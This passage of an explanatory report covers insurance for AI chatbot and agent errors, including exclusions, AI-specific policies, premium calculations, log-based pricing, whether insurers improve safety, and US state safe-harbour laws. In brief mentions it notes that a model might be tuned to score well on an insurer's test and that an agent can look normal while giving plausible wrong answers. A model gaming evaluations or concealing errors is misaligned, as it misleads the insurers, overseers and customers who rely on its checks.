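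Sources also disagree about whether exclusions have spread beyond general liability. In Risk & Insurance, Ryan Griffin, who arranges cyber insurance for companies, wrote in July that E&O, cyber and directors' policies have no AI exclusions and that most AI losses are already covered. That is wrong as a general statement, because Berkley's exclusion is for E&O and directors' policies, and the Trades Coverage count includes E&O. Griffin may still be right about the typical policy. But Insurance Business' *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* cites research by the broker Willis, which found that during 2025 professional liability insurers went from not mentioning AI in their policies to either expressly covering it or adding absolute exclusions.

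A deployer may not notice the change. Erin Kenneally, the founder of an AI risk company, said that most companies have not bought AI-specific policies (Hinton, 2026, *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover*). Small businesses, such as family-run hotels, are most at risk because, unlike large companies, they usually don't have staff who read renewal documents.

### Policies written for AI

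Affirmative cover is insurance whose wording expressly includes AI errors. Some insurers add it to existing policies. In June 2026, the specialist insurer CFC added explicit AI wording to seven of its product lines, including professional liability and cyber. An existing policy with this wording may be the simplest solution for a travel agency, since one insurer then covers a mistake whether the agency's chatbot or an employee made it.

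Other companies sell separate AI policies, and Armilla, a Canadian start-up, is among the best known. It is a Lloyd's coverholder, meaning it sells policies on behalf of insurers who bear the risk. *Armilla AI* (Lloyd's) describes it as the first coverholder dedicated solely to AI liability, with customers that include AI vendors and businesses using AI. Its backers are Chaucer, Axis Capital, Swiss Re and Greenlight Re, according to *AI coverage gaps widen as reinsurers play catchup, Lockton Re warns* (Araullo, 2026).

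Armilla's first liability policy, launched in spring 2025, was for American businesses but covered claims from anywhere in the world. According to Insurance Journal (2025), it covers hallucinations, gradual decline in a model's performance, other departures from expected behaviour, and the cost of defending the resulting claims. FF News' *Armilla AI Raises Lloyd's-Backed Coverage to $25M* (2026) reports that by March 2026 Armilla offered up to $25 million per organisation, with broader cover for AI agents. Armilla assesses a customer's AI system before providing cover, and Chaucer has said that it will not insure systems it considers too likely to fail.

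Testudo launched in January 2026 and also sells through Lloyd's. Its policy, as the Big "I" described it before the launch, covers third parties' financial losses from negligent errors or misstatements in AI output. It also covers injury, property damage, defamation, intellectual property claims and accidental disclosure of data. This policy is close to what the hotel customer needs the travel agency to have.

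Testudo targets medium and large businesses that use other companies' AI, including customer service chatbots, and does not require a lengthy audit. It planned to turn away developers and businesses that customise a general-purpose model to create their own product. A travel agency that uses a supplier's chatbot could apply, but might not qualify if it had customised a model itself. The only available figure for Testudo's coverage limit, $9.25 million per policyholder, comes from AgentInsured, an anonymous industry website.

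aiSure, a product from Munich Re, one of the world's largest reinsurers, provides performance warranties for AI developers and for businesses that run AI internally, according to Risk & Insurance's *Traditional Insurance Leaves Enterprises Exposed as AI Liability Claims Surge*. In an example from CSIS, Munich Re evaluated an AI tool for screening mortgages before insuring its performance. A developer with this backing can promise its customers a certain level of accuracy and have the money to pay if the tool falls short.

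The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) focuses on AI agents, which it certifies against its own standard, AIUC-1. Agents need wider cover than chatbots because they can move money and operate other software. A policy that covered only misstatements might not cover an agent booking the wrong hotel, since the agent may not have said anything false.

The limits on specialist policies are still low compared with the possible claims. CSIS puts the highest at $25 million to $50 million per policyholder. That is plenty for most travel agencies, but not for a company whose chatbot has misled millions of people.

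### A chatbot that was never very accurate

These products use two triggers. A liability policy requires a valid legal claim, whereas a performance policy pays when the AI system performs below an agreed level, even if no customer makes a claim. Armilla's original policy combined the two, paying only if a third party sued and the AI had performed worse than expected.

Armilla told the Financial Times that it could pay if the share of a chatbot's answers that were correct fell from 95% to 85%. A mistake would not be enough by itself. Armilla thought its policy would have covered Air Canada's loss, but only if the chatbot was found to have performed worse than expected. One invented refund rule does not prove that, so the airline would have needed records of how the chatbot answered many other customers.

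The difference between the triggers is clearest with a chatbot that has always been slightly inaccurate. Suppose one answers 10,000 questions a month about refunds and has been right 92% of the time since launch, so it gives 800 wrong answers a month. If one in 20 of these costs a customer $150, 40 customers lose a total of $6,000 every month.

A policy that pays only if the chatbot's accuracy falls would pay nothing here, because accuracy has not changed since the insurer tested it. A liability policy like Testudo's does not require a fall in accuracy, so it can cover a good legal claim from any of the 40 customers. The business could still have to pay small claims itself if they are below the deductible. The insurer might also object that the business knew about the 8% error rate and did not disclose it when applying.

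If accuracy falls to 82%, there are 1,800 wrong answers a month, and 90 customers lose a total of $13,500. A policy that requires a decline in accuracy can now apply, but it must specify whether it covers all 90 customers or only the 50 added by the decline. Covering all 90 seems more workable, because it would be unreasonable to ask a customer to prove that she received one of the additional wrong answers.

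A pure performance warranty would not help the 92% chatbot's customers unless the developer had promised the business higher accuracy. If the developer had guaranteed 95%, the warranty could pay out from the first month. But the money would go to the business, which could keep it unless the customers had legal claims of their own.

Armilla's launch statement describes the trigger more broadly, as AI that fails to perform as intended or generates critical errors, hallucinations or inaccuracies leading to damages. An airline could argue that an invented refund rule meets this description even if its chatbot had always invented a few. But the policy wording, not the statement, would decide the matter, so a buyer should ask in writing whether a steady error rate counts. Wallens (2025) rightly cautioned in *AI hallucinations cover launched in first wave of new insurance products* that the new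 policies covered only some AI errors.

### What can consumers buy for themselves?

None of these AI policies is for consumers. A person who wants her own protection has to rely on ordinary insurance, which works fairly well for injuries but poorly for lost money.

If someone is hurt by following a chatbot's dangerous medical advice, her health insurance will normally pay for treatment regardless of who was at fault. Disability insurance may replace some of her wages. Neither insurer needs to know how the chatbot worked, although each may try to recover its costs from the chatbot's supplier.

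Home insurance covers fire, theft and similar damage to the policyholder's property, and her liability if she injures somebody or damages their property. It doesn't cover a refund she lost because a chatbot gave her a wrong answer. If a chatbot gives her bad advice about a boiler and her kitchen burns down, the policy should cover the fire as it would any other accidental fire.

Home insurers also sell cyber add-ons, including some supplied by HSB, a Munich Re subsidiary. The Big "I" describes add-ons that cover cyberattacks, extortion, cyberbullying and online fraud. This cover could help a woman who pays a fake travel agency after talking to its chatbot, but it would not normally help if the agency was real and its chatbot was wrong, because nobody defrauded her.

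According to the Big "I", some home insurers in certain states now also exclude personal injury claims arising from AI-generated content. In insurance, personal injury means wrongs such as libel, not physical harm. A man who publishes Claude's false accusation about a local restaurant might therefore have no cover if the owner sues him, and he could also have to indemnify Anthropic.

Travel insurance can help the hotel customer, but a standard policy usually won't, because it covers cancellation only for listed reasons such as illness, and these don't usually include a chatbot's mistake. "Cancel for any reason" cover typically repays 50% to 75% of the cost if she bought it soon after booking and cancelled at least a couple of days before the trip. On a $600 room, she would get back $300 to $450 without having to prove that the chatbot misled her.

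Legal expenses insurance pays for a lawyer to pursue a claim. It is common in Germany, and British insurers often sell it as an add-on to home insurance. Insurers generally require the claim to have a reasonable chance of success and may refuse to fund very small claims, so this insurance is more useful for a $6,000 loss than a $600 one.

### Claiming from the deployer's insurer

In most American states, an injured person must sue the business that harmed her before she can sue its insurer. If she wins and the business does not pay, state law may let her claim from the insurer up to the policy limit. California, for example, requires liability policies to allow this after a judgment for bodily injury, death or property damage. Its rule does not mention purely financial losses, so someone whose only loss is a refund may need another route, such as taking over the business's own rights against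 its insurer.

A few states give claimants broader rights. Wisconsin allows direct claims against the insurer for negligence. Louisiana was long the best-known example, but since 2024 it has allowed direct claims only in limited circumstances, such as when the policyholder is insolvent. In Britain, the Third Parties (Rights against Insurers) Act 2010 lets a customer of an insolvent travel agency, for example, claim against the agency's insurer without first suing the agency. France and Spain give injured people a general right to claim directly from a liability insurer.

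These rights do not add cover, because the insurer can usually still rely on the policy's limits and exclusions. If the agency's E&O policy contains Berkley's exclusion, she gains nothing by suing the insurer instead of the agency.

She may not know who the insurer is either. In American federal courts, a defendant has to disclose any insurance policy that may cover the claim, but small claims courts usually have no equivalent rule. The best she can do is complain in writing as soon as she discovers the mistake, say how much she wants, and ask the business to notify its insurer. Under a claims-made policy, the business can lose cover for her complaint if it reports it too late.

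## Can insurers price AI mistakes, and does insurance reduce them?

Insurers set low limits and broad exclusions partly because they do not know what to charge for AI mistakes. A premium depends on the frequency and cost of claims, the insurer's expenses, and a margin for years worse than expected. Car insurers can estimate frequency and cost from millions of past claims, but insurers have very few past claims over chatbots. Because so many businesses use the same models, the margin can also exceed the rest of the premium.

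### Building a premium

Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 travel agencies, each with a 1% chance per year of a chatbot error that costs the insurer $50,000. The expected annual loss is $500 per agency, or $500,000 in total. If sales and administration cost another $200 per agency, the insurer has to charge each agency $700 a year to break even on average.

It also has to survive the bad years. The standard deviation measures how far losses typically stray from the average. For one agency it is $50,000 × √(0.01 × 0.99), or about $4,975. For the whole group it is:

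4,975 × √(n × (1 + (n − 1) × r))

Here n is the number of agencies and r is the correlation between any two agencies' losses, which is 0 if claims are independent and 1 if the agencies always have claims in the same years. With independent claims, the standard deviation of the total is about $157,000, so in most years the insurer will pay between $340,000 and $660,000. With a correlation of 0.1, the standard deviation is about $1.58 million, although the expected loss is still $500,000.

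The insurer needs capital to absorb this variation, and its investors want a return on that capital. The table assumes that the insurer holds capital equal to three standard deviations and pays investors 10% a year on it.

| | Independent claims | Correlation of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Capital held | $472,000 | $4.74 million |
| Expected loss per agency | $500 | $500 |
| Expenses per agency | $200 | $200 |
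| Cost of capital per agency | $47 | $474 |
| Premium | $747 | $1,174 |

Correlation also removes most of the benefit of having more customers. If the insurer grows from 1,000 agencies to 10,000, the standard deviation per agency falls from $157 to $50 when claims are independent. With a correlation of 0.1, it falls only from $1,580 to $1,574.

### When policyholders share a model

Even a correlation of 0.1 can mean that many agencies have claims in the same year. For example, each agency might have a 0.55% chance of a claim in 49 years out of 50. In the other year, a faulty update to a model that many of them use makes their chatbots misstate refund rules, and 23% of the agencies have a claim. The average chance of a claim is still about 1% a year.

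The insurer pays about $275,000 in an ordinary year and $11.5 million in the year of the faulty update. The $4.74 million of capital in the table would cover less than half of the larger amount. Holding enough capital to survive that year would add about $1,100 to each premium instead of $474, bringing the premium to roughly $1,800. There is also about an 80% chance that an insurer with ten years of claims would never have seen such a failure. It would then estimate the expected loss from its own records at about $275 per agency instead of $500.

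Xu and colleagues give a formula for the variance per customer that remains however many customers the insurer has. If a common failure happens with probability q, this variance is q × (1 − q) × the square of the difference between the average loss in a failure year and an ordinary year. In this example, the averages are $11,500 and $275 per agency, so the standard deviation per agency cannot fall below about $1,570.

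The assumption of a shared model is realistic. Trout and colleagues report that three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of deployments. They also note that employees can fall for the same trick but, unlike AI agents, do not all change overnight in the same way. The broker WTW warns, in a report summarised in Risk & Insurance's *AI Liability Is No Longer a Future Problem for Risk Managers*, that one failure could cause losses under several kinds of policy at once. An insurer therefore cannot fully protect itself by selling a mix of professional liability, cyber and directors' cover.

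The danger that one fault produces many claims at once is called accumulation risk, and it does not always come from a shared model. *RAND Read The Filings. Most Carriers Are Silent On AI Losses* (Hinton, 2026) describes a study in which Sasha Romanosky and Celine Robinson of RAND, an American research institute, identify "legal shock" as one danger. A legal shock is a ruling that suddenly makes a common practice unlawful for many companies. For example, if a state's highest court decided that a warning above a chatbot never excuses a wrong answer, businesses using different models could face claims in the same month.

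Trout and colleagues advise insurers to exclude failures at the model's supplier until such failures become insurable. In the example, this would reduce the expected loss per agency to about $275 and remove most of the need for extra capital. But most of the 230 agencies with claims in the bad year would have no cover, in the year when the most travellers needed their money back. The exclusion would also be hard to enforce, because the insurer would need detailed logs to prove that the model, and not the agency's own software, had caused the error.

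### Few claims to learn from

The 1% in the example is an assumption, and an insurer would struggle to replace it with a real figure. Romanosky and Robinson examined 713 public incidents involving generative AI and 249 lawsuits, drawn from separate databases. Hinton reports that 84% of the incidents concerned misinformation and deepfakes, while 60% of the lawsuits concerned intellectual property or how developers had trained their models. The remaining 114 incidents and 99 lawsuits covered everything else. Some of the misinformation may have come from ordinary chatbots giving wrong answers, but the categories do not separate these cases from deliberate deception.

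Companies deploying AI would buy most of the insurance, but they barely appear in the data, as Sellers (2026) notes in *Deepfakes and copyright suits are writing AI's first loss history*. Even with a complete list of their mistakes, an insurer could not calculate how often mistakes happen without also knowing how many times people had used the systems without trouble.

Researchers do not agree on the number of lawsuits either. Gallagher Re, MIT and the insurer Testudo counted more than 700 American lawsuits over generative AI, according to Risk & Insurance. Trout and colleagues cite about 800 filed by consumers in 2025 alone, up 140% from 2024. The counts presumably use different definitions of an AI lawsuit, which makes it harder to calculate a premium from them.

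Insurers' own claims records are also a poor guide to AI losses. *AI Losses Are Hiding Inside Other Insurance Claims, Allianz Says* (Hinton, 2026) reports that businesses rank AI as their second-biggest risk, yet it does not appear among the top 20 categories in claims data. Allianz, a large German insurer, says this is because insurers record many AI losses as cyber, directors' or product liability claims, and most insurers have no system for tracking AI's role. Michael Daum, who leads its new AI claims centre, calls the confirmed losses "almost certainly just the tip of the iceberg". He may be right, but with records this poor, the losses could also be fairly small.

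Insurers use nine standard criteria to judge whether they can cover a new risk, including whether losses are random and whether the insurer can estimate them. CSIS cites a 2025 assessment by the Geneva Association, an insurers' research group, in which generative AI failed three of the criteria and did poorly on five more.

### Using tests instead of past claims

Even a good record of claims would go out of date quickly. Air Canada's chatbot misled Jake Moffatt in November 2022, a few weeks before the launch of ChatGPT, and the tribunal did not rule until 2024. An insurer that used that case to price cover for a chatbot today would be relying on evidence about an older technology. Trout and colleagues point out that the length of task an AI agent can complete alone doubles roughly every four months. An annual policy could easily outlast the model that the insurer assessed.

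They also try to measure whether AI is becoming safer per use. Their index of incidents combines public databases, lawsuits and AI companies' disclosures, and their index of usage combines messages, business spending and the volume of text processed. From 2023 to 2025, incidents roughly doubled each year, while usage grew about 4.5 times each year. Over the two years, incidents rose about fourfold and usage about 20-fold, so incidents per unit of usage fell by about 80%.

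Trout and colleagues say the data are too noisy, and cover too short a period, to support strong conclusions. The index also mixes very different events, including deliberate misuse. The decline may partly reflect people learning which tasks not to give to AI. And if agents now process far more text per task, usage could rise faster than the number of decisions that might hurt somebody.

The total number of errors matters to an insurer, as well as the error rate. If a travel agency's chatbot handles 4.5 times as many conversations at half the error rate, it will still make more than twice as many errors. The authors therefore suggest basing premiums on how much a customer uses AI, not just on its revenue or number of employees.

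The largest claims may also be getting larger. Trout and colleagues contrast Moffatt's refund with a lawsuit against Google by Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota solar company, which alleges that false statements in Google's AI search results cost it tens of millions of dollars in contracts. A few claims that large could make an insurer lose more money even if it sees fewer claims per conversation.

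They propose using test scores to help set the premium. Before covering the travel agency, the insurer could ask its chatbot several thousand questions about refunds and compare the answers with the actual rules. It could then repeat the test whenever the model changed, instead of waiting years for customers to sue. This seems sensible for a chatbot with one narrow job, since the insurer can tell which answers are right.

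An insurer cannot set a premium from a test score alone. If a chatbot gets 8% of test questions wrong, the insurer still has to estimate how many wrong answers will cost a customer money, how many of those customers will claim, and how many will win. The chatbot could also make more mistakes with customers than on the test if they ask questions the test did not include, or if the supplier tuned it to do well on the test.

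Insurers have priced the risks of a new technology with little data before. According to Trout and colleagues, insurers in the 1970s estimated that a serious nuclear accident would happen about once in 400 reactor-years, while a government report estimated once in 20,000. A later study found that the insurers were roughly right. This is encouraging, though chatbots change much faster than reactor designs.

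The lead author, Cristian Trout, works for the AI insurance company AIUC, which produced the index and would benefit if insurers adopted the testing the paper recommends. His co-authors include employees of other insurers and of Anthropic and OpenAI, and a disclaimer states that co-authors do not necessarily agree with every claim. Trout's job is a good reason for someone else to check the index, but it does not explain his views. *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout 2026) had earlier made a similar case for insurance, using research he completed before joining the company.

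### Careful and careless customers

Some of the 1,000 travel agencies will be more careful than others. Suppose half of them check their chatbots regularly and have an expected loss of $200 a year, while the other half don't and have an expected loss of $800. If the insurer can't tell them apart, it has to charge everyone at least $700, including $200 for expenses. A fair price for the careful agencies would be $400, so many of them may go without cover. If they all leave, the insurer has to charge the remaining agencies $1,000.

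This is adverse selection, in which the people most likely to claim are also the most likely to buy insurance. It matters more when the insurer knows much less about the risk than the customer. Trout and colleagues cite a survey in which nearly half of the underwriters at Lloyd's thought their customers managed AI risk adequately. In a separate survey, only one in five businesses said they had mature controls for autonomous agents. The surveys asked different people different questions, but together they suggest some underwriters are too optimistic.

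Insurers need to know more than which model a business uses. When researchers tried to extract copyrighted books from several leading models of similar ability, the results varied widely, apparently because some developers had much better safeguards. A travel agency's own safeguards could matter just as much. One agency might require its chatbot to quote the booking terms, while another lets the same model answer from memory.

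Insurance can also make policyholders less careful, a problem called moral hazard. Suppose a large travel agency pays someone $30,000 a year to check its chatbot's answers, and this prevents $50,000 of claims a year. Without insurance, the agency saves $20,000 a year by employing the checker. If an insurer would pay those claims, the agency could save $30,000 a year by cutting the job, and the insurer would pay an extra $50,000.

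A deductible gives the agency some reason to keep checking. The insurer can also offer a discount for the checks or make them a condition of cover. But then it has to find out whether the agency is still doing them eight months into the policy, and it can't learn that from a questionnaire at renewal.

### Pricing from an agent's activity records

Xu and colleagues try to solve these problems by pricing what an agent does instead of which model it uses. AI agents normally keep a log of their actions. The method turns this log into a price in three steps:

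1. Software sorts each action by type, such as reading a file, sending a message, moving money or deleting data.
2. Fixed rules score the action on five features, including how many people or systems it could affect and how hard it would be to undo. Reversibility multiplies the rest of the score, so an action that only reads a file adds no risk.
3. More rules combine the scores with the value of the customer's assets and the policy's deductible and limit, to estimate what the insurer would pay.

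The premium is the expected loss, plus a percentage of that loss, plus a margin for bad years that depends on the average of the worst 5% of losses.

Xu and colleagues tested the method on 25,000 simulated tasks and 1,000 real logs from coding agents. In the simulation, charging every user of a product the same price produced an average error of $17,700 per task. Using the logs reduced this to $569. With the flat price, low-risk customers overpaid by $17,000 to $20,000 per task, while businesses using agents for financial work underpaid by up to $55,000. Low-risk customers left when they could, and the price rose towards the cost of insuring those businesses.

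No insurer had paid real claims on any of these tasks, so the authors' rules generated both the losses and the information used to predict them. This partly guaranteed a close match, which makes the improvement in accuracy less impressive. Experts accepted 295 of 300 sample labels, but the authors acknowledge that this does not confirm the dollar amounts. On 5,000 real coding logs, their risk score was only modestly good at ranking dangerous runs above safe ones, scoring 0.637 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

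The paper's most useful result is that more accurate premiums changed who paid but did not reduce the worst losses. Those losses fell only when the system also used the log to stop risky actions for review before they took effect. On the real coding logs, this reduced the average of the worst 5% of losses by 72% and required reviewing 18.8% of tasks. A panel of AI reviewers achieved the same reduction but had to review 51.3% of tasks.

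Accurate pricing also did not keep the simulated insurer solvent. Adding a heavy charge for the worst losses raised the rate at which premiums covered claims and administration from 4.5% to 79.8%, but fewer customers bought the insurance. The travel agencies would face the same choice between paying an $1,800 premium and relying on an insurer that might not be able to pay claims.

For consumers, this method would work better for an agent that books hotels than for a chatbot that answers questions. If an agent pays $310 for a room, the log records the amount, and a rule can compare it with the customer's $250 limit. But if a chatbot misstates a refund policy, the log records only that it sent a message, and the rules do not check whether the message was true. The method is also limited to agents with a defined role and limited permissions, which excludes general-purpose assistants.

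### Do insurers make products safer?

Supporters of AI insurance often argue that insurers will reduce mistakes as well as pay for them. An insurer that bears the losses has a financial reason to find out what causes them, demand better practices, and charge careless customers more. Trout and colleagues give several historical examples; the most relevant here are electrical equipment and anaesthesia.

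In 1894 insurers founded Underwriters Laboratories to investigate fires caused by electrical equipment, which was then new. It wrote safety standards and certified products that met them. Insurers came to use its mark to decide whether to provide cover, and legislators later wrote the standards into law.

Anaesthetists faced rising malpractice premiums in the 1970s. Their professional society and malpractice insurers began collecting confidential records of past claims to work out what had gone wrong and recommend safer practices. Doctors who adopted these practices got discounts of 15% to 25%. Deaths fell from about one in 10,000 patients in the 1970s to one in 100,000 in the 1990s. The share of claims involving death or permanent brain damage fell from 56% to 32%.

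Insurance was probably not the only cause of the fall in deaths. Hospitals also acquired much better equipment for monitoring patients' oxygen in the 1980s, although the claims records helped to show why they needed it. The insurers' influence is also hard to separate from that of the anaesthetists' society, which had strong reasons to reduce deaths whatever happened to premiums.

Daniel Schwarcz, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, and Josephine Wolff, a cybersecurity scholar at Tufts University, are less hopeful. In their view, cyber insurers mostly did not discover which security measures worked or make their customers adopt them, although many people had expected them to. They think liability and insurance are unlikely to do much better with AI.

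*How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity*, a 2023 paper by Daniel Woods and his co-authors, suggests one reason insurers learned little from the breaches they paid for. The researchers interviewed lawyers, investigators, insurers and others who respond to cyberattacks. Lawyers worried that a written account of what went wrong would help people suing the company, so they often discouraged investigators from making recommendations and refused to give insurers written findings.

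Trout and colleagues agree with much of this criticism. They say that cyber insurers kept their data to themselves and competed for customers by asking for less security. Insurers could have demanded multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login, much earlier, but they did so only after a surge in ransomware. Premiums rose sharply in 2020 and 2021. When a business has cyber insurance, the policy covers only 28% of the losses in an average breach.

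Abraham and Sharkey (2026), in *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, are more optimistic. They predict that worries about insuring AI liability will prove exaggerated or unwarranted, and describe cyber insurance as a "thriving" American business with $16.6 billion in premiums. Trout and colleagues put the worldwide figure at about $16 billion, so Abraham and Sharkey may have mistaken a global total for an American one. A market can also thrive without making anyone safer, because insurers can profit even when cyberattacks are frequent if they charge enough.

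Trout and colleagues think AI insurers would find it easier than cyber insurers to learn from mistakes, because the rate at which a chatbot invents facts does not help hackers or reveal personal data, so insurers could share it more freely. But a company's lawyers have another reason to keep that rate secret. A report that the company's chatbot was wrong 8% of the time, and that managers knew, would be strong evidence for a customer claiming negligence. The fear of litigation that silenced cyber investigators could easily silence people investigating AI mistakes too.

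Cyber insurance seems the better precedent, because it also involves software that changes quickly and customers whose systems the insurer cannot easily inspect. AI insurers have one advantage, since they can test a chatbot with thousands of ordinary questions before offering cover. A cyber insurer can hire someone to attack a customer's network, but cannot test it against attacks that nobody has invented yet.

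So far, insurers have influenced AI mostly by refusing to cover it. CSIS describes this as regulating "by withdrawal", because businesses often avoid activities they cannot insure. A hotel may switch off its chatbot if its policy excludes AI mistakes, but the exclusion provides no guidance on how to run a safer one.

### Do small losses ever reach the premium?

An insurer has a reason to prevent a loss only if it expects to pay for it. The chatbot from the previous section was right 92% of the time and cost 40 customers $150 each every month, which is $72,000 a year spread over 480 people. If one in 20 of them complains and gets the money back, the business pays 24 refunds, or $3,600, and an insurer whose policy has a $25,000 deductible pays nothing.

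Suppose the business could increase the chatbot's accuracy to 98% for $20,000 a year. Its customers' losses would fall by $54,000, to $18,000. But the business would save only $2,700 in refunds, and the insurer would save nothing, so it would have no reason to offer a discount. A purely self-interested business would keep the worse chatbot, with or without insurance.

Many of these losses will not appear in the data that insurers use either. In *Visible to the Court* (2026), a study of AI disputes in American federal court opinions, chatbots accounted for less than 5% of the total. Federal courts generally cannot hear a dispute under state law unless it involves more than $75,000, so the $600 hotel claim would have to go elsewhere, most likely to a small claims court whose decisions few people read.

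Some customers never discover that they have a claim. Trout and colleagues warn that an AI agent can appear to work normally while giving plausible but wrong answers. If a chatbot promises a refund that does not exist, the customer finds out when the company refuses to pay. But if it wrongly tells her she is not entitled to a refund, she may just believe it, which saves the company money.

An insurer may have to pay for small losses if customers sue as a group. If all 480 customers joined one case and the policy treated their claims as a single loss, the insurer would pay $47,000 of the $72,000, plus any legal costs the policy covered. It would then have a good reason to care about the difference between 92% and 98%. But some consumer terms, including OpenAI's and Microsoft's, do not allow class actions.

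The historical successes involved losses that insurers could hardly avoid noticing. An electrical fire cost a property insurer money whether or not the owner sued the manufacturer, because the owner's policy covered the building. A death during surgery was serious enough to justify hiring a lawyer. A misquoted hotel price isn't covered by the customer's own insurance and is too small a loss to justify hiring a lawyer, so there is less reason to expect liability insurers to prevent it.

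First-party cover could do better, because customers can claim without suing anyone. If American Express's guarantee takes effect, the company will receive claims from customers who would never have sued over a $310 room. It could use these claims to work out which registered agents ignore price limits most often, and remove the worst from its list. It would still learn little about the noisy rooms, since it may refuse those claims.

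## Which laws already shield AI suppliers, and on what conditions?

An insurer pricing AI mistakes also has to know which claims a statute will block. Utah, Texas and Colorado have all passed AI laws that protect suppliers, but mostly from regulators. A customer who loses $600 because of a chatbot's wrong answer can still sue in all three states, much as before. Section 230, a federal law from 1996, is more likely to block her claim, although courts increasingly doubt that it covers text written by AI.

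### Four kinds of protection

Suppose a state requires companies to test their chatbots. A company does the tests badly, and faces both a fine and a customer's lawsuit. The legislature could protect it in four ways:

- Immunity ends the case even if the company was careless. In its strongest form, the company does not have to go through a trial at all.
- With an affirmative defence, the company has to prove that it met the conditions, such as testing the chatbot before release. It may have to hand over a lot of evidence first.
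- Under a presumption of reasonable care, the court assumes that the company was careful until the other side shows otherwise.
- A cure period gives the company time to fix a violation before the regulator can take it to court.

The last two are weaker than they sound. A customer who sues for negligence already has to prove carelessness, so a presumption that the company was careful adds little. A cure period protects future customers but does not compensate those already harmed. If a chatbot misquotes a refund rule to 200 people in March and the company corrects it in May, the regulator may drop the case even though none of the 200 has been repaid.

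A legislature can extend a safe harbour to private lawsuits. A 2018 Ohio law, for example, gives businesses that follow a recognised cybersecurity framework an affirmative defence against tort claims over data breaches. None of the three states' AI laws offers an equivalent defence for wrong answers.

| Law | Who is protected | From what | Main condition | Effect on a consumer's own lawsuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
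| Utah, AI disclosure | Businesses and licensed professionals | Penalties for not disclosing AI | A clear AI label at the start and throughout | None |
| Utah, mental health chatbots | Suppliers of these chatbots | Licensing claims | A filed safety policy that the supplier follows | None on ordinary injury claims |
| Texas | Developers and deployers | Attorney general's claims under the act | Several alternatives, including a cure within 60 days | Probably none |
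| Colorado, cure period | Developers and deployers | Attorney general's claims under the act | A cure within 60 days | None |
| Colorado, intended use | Developers | Discrimination claims | The deployer used the system in a way the developer did not intend | May block a claim against the developer |
| Section 230 | Online services | Claims that treat them as the publisher of other people's content | Somebody else provided the content | Blocks the claim if it applies |

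### Utah's AI label

Utah's first safe harbour concerns whether customers know they are talking to a machine. The Utah Legislature's *Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a chapter of the state code that SB 226 rewrote, requires a business that uses generative AI in a consumer transaction to disclose this if the customer clearly asks. People in licensed occupations, such as nurses, must disclose it without being asked in high-risk interactions, which include personalised medical advice that a patient might reasonably act on.

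Utah cannot penalise a missing disclosure if the AI system clearly identified itself both at the outset and throughout the interaction. The statute joins these two conditions with "and", so a single notice on the first screen is not enough. *Overview of Utah's 2025 Enacted AI Legislation* (Gluck, 2025) presents them as alternatives. The system can say that it is generative AI, that it is an AI assistant, or that it is not human.

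Without the safe harbour, a business that breaks the disclosure rules risks a fine of up to $2,500 per violation. A court can also order it to give up money it received and pass that money to the people it harmed. Davis Polk's *Utah scales back reach of generative AI consumer protection law* notes that the act gives consumers no private right of action, so they cannot bring such a case themselves.

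A travel agency in Salt Lake City could qualify for the safe harbour by putting "AI assistant" above every message from its chatbot. If the chatbot then wrongly told a customer that she could cancel for free, the label would protect the agency only from a fine for hiding the AI. The act preserves all other rights and remedies, so she could still sue for misrepresentation.

Under another section of the act, a business accused of breaking a law that Utah's consumer protection division enforces cannot defend itself by arguing that generative AI made the statement. Air Canada seemed to make much the same argument in *Moffatt*. Utah's legislature amended this section in 2026 but did not change the safe harbour. A broader California rule, in force since January 2026, stops anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously.

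### Utah's defence for mental health chatbots

Utah's second protection, an affirmative defence for suppliers of mental health chatbots, took effect on 7 May 2025 under HB 452. The defence covers generative AI that holds conversations like those between a patient and a therapist, if the supplier claims, or a reasonable person would believe, that the AI can provide therapy or help with a mental health condition. It does not cover apps that only play scripted meditations.

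Under the Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2025), the supplier has to prove four things:

1. It wrote a policy for the chatbot and put it into practice.
2. It keeps records of the underlying models, the training data, its handling of users' data, its compliance with health privacy rules, and its continuing work on accuracy and safety.
3. It filed the policy with the state and paid any fee.
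4. It was complying with everything in the filed policy at the time of the alleged violation.

The policy must state the chatbot's purpose, abilities and limits. It must also describe 15 kinds of procedure. For example, the supplier has to involve licensed therapists in developing the chatbot, give users a way to report harmful conversations, respond in real time when somebody is in acute physical danger, and put users' safety ahead of profit.

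The most ambitious requirement is that the supplier test the chatbot before release and regularly afterwards to ensure that its output poses no greater risk than therapy with a licensed therapist. This seems very hard to measure, because there is no agreed figure for how often therapists harm their patients. A supplier will probably argue that it only has to prove it ran the tests described in its policy, which is much easier than proving that its chatbot is as safe as a therapist.

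A company that does all this gets a narrow defence, which applies only to alleged violations of two subsections of the state's licensing law, set out in the Utah Legislature's *Unlawful and unprofessional conduct*. The first covers unlawful conduct, including practising a profession without the required licence, which is a reasonable concern for a company whose chatbot talks like a therapist. The second covers unprofessional conduct.

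Suppose such a chatbot tells a man with bipolar disorder to stop taking his medication, and he spends two weeks in hospital. The supplier can use the defence if the state accuses it of practising therapy without a licence, but not if the man sues for negligence or a defective product. If his lawsuit also alleged unlicensed practice, the defence could defeat that claim, but his ordinary injury claims would continue, so the supplier's liability insurance would still have a claim to cover.

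The filed policy could help either side in that lawsuit. The supplier could present its tests as evidence that it took reasonable care. But if it had promised monthly safety reviews and carried out only two in a year, the man's lawyers would cite the policy as evidence against it.

The defence does not cover HB 452's own rules. A supplier that sells users' messages or disguises advertisements can be fined up to $2,500 per violation, however good its policy. Several summaries make the defence sound much broader than it is. An article in the National Law Review calls it a defence to "violations of the law", and the Future of Privacy Forum's *Chatbots in Check* describes it under the heading of enforcement without mentioning the licensing limit. The bill's official summary also refers to "rebuttable presumptions", which appear nowhere in the operative text.

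### Texas and the NIST framework

The *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act* has applied since 1 January 2026. It contains many protections, but it prohibits so little that a company would rarely need them after an ordinary mistake. For example, a private company may not deploy an AI system intending to encourage suicide or crime, or to discriminate unlawfully. A travel agency whose chatbot accidentally misstates a refund rule has not violated any of these prohibitions.

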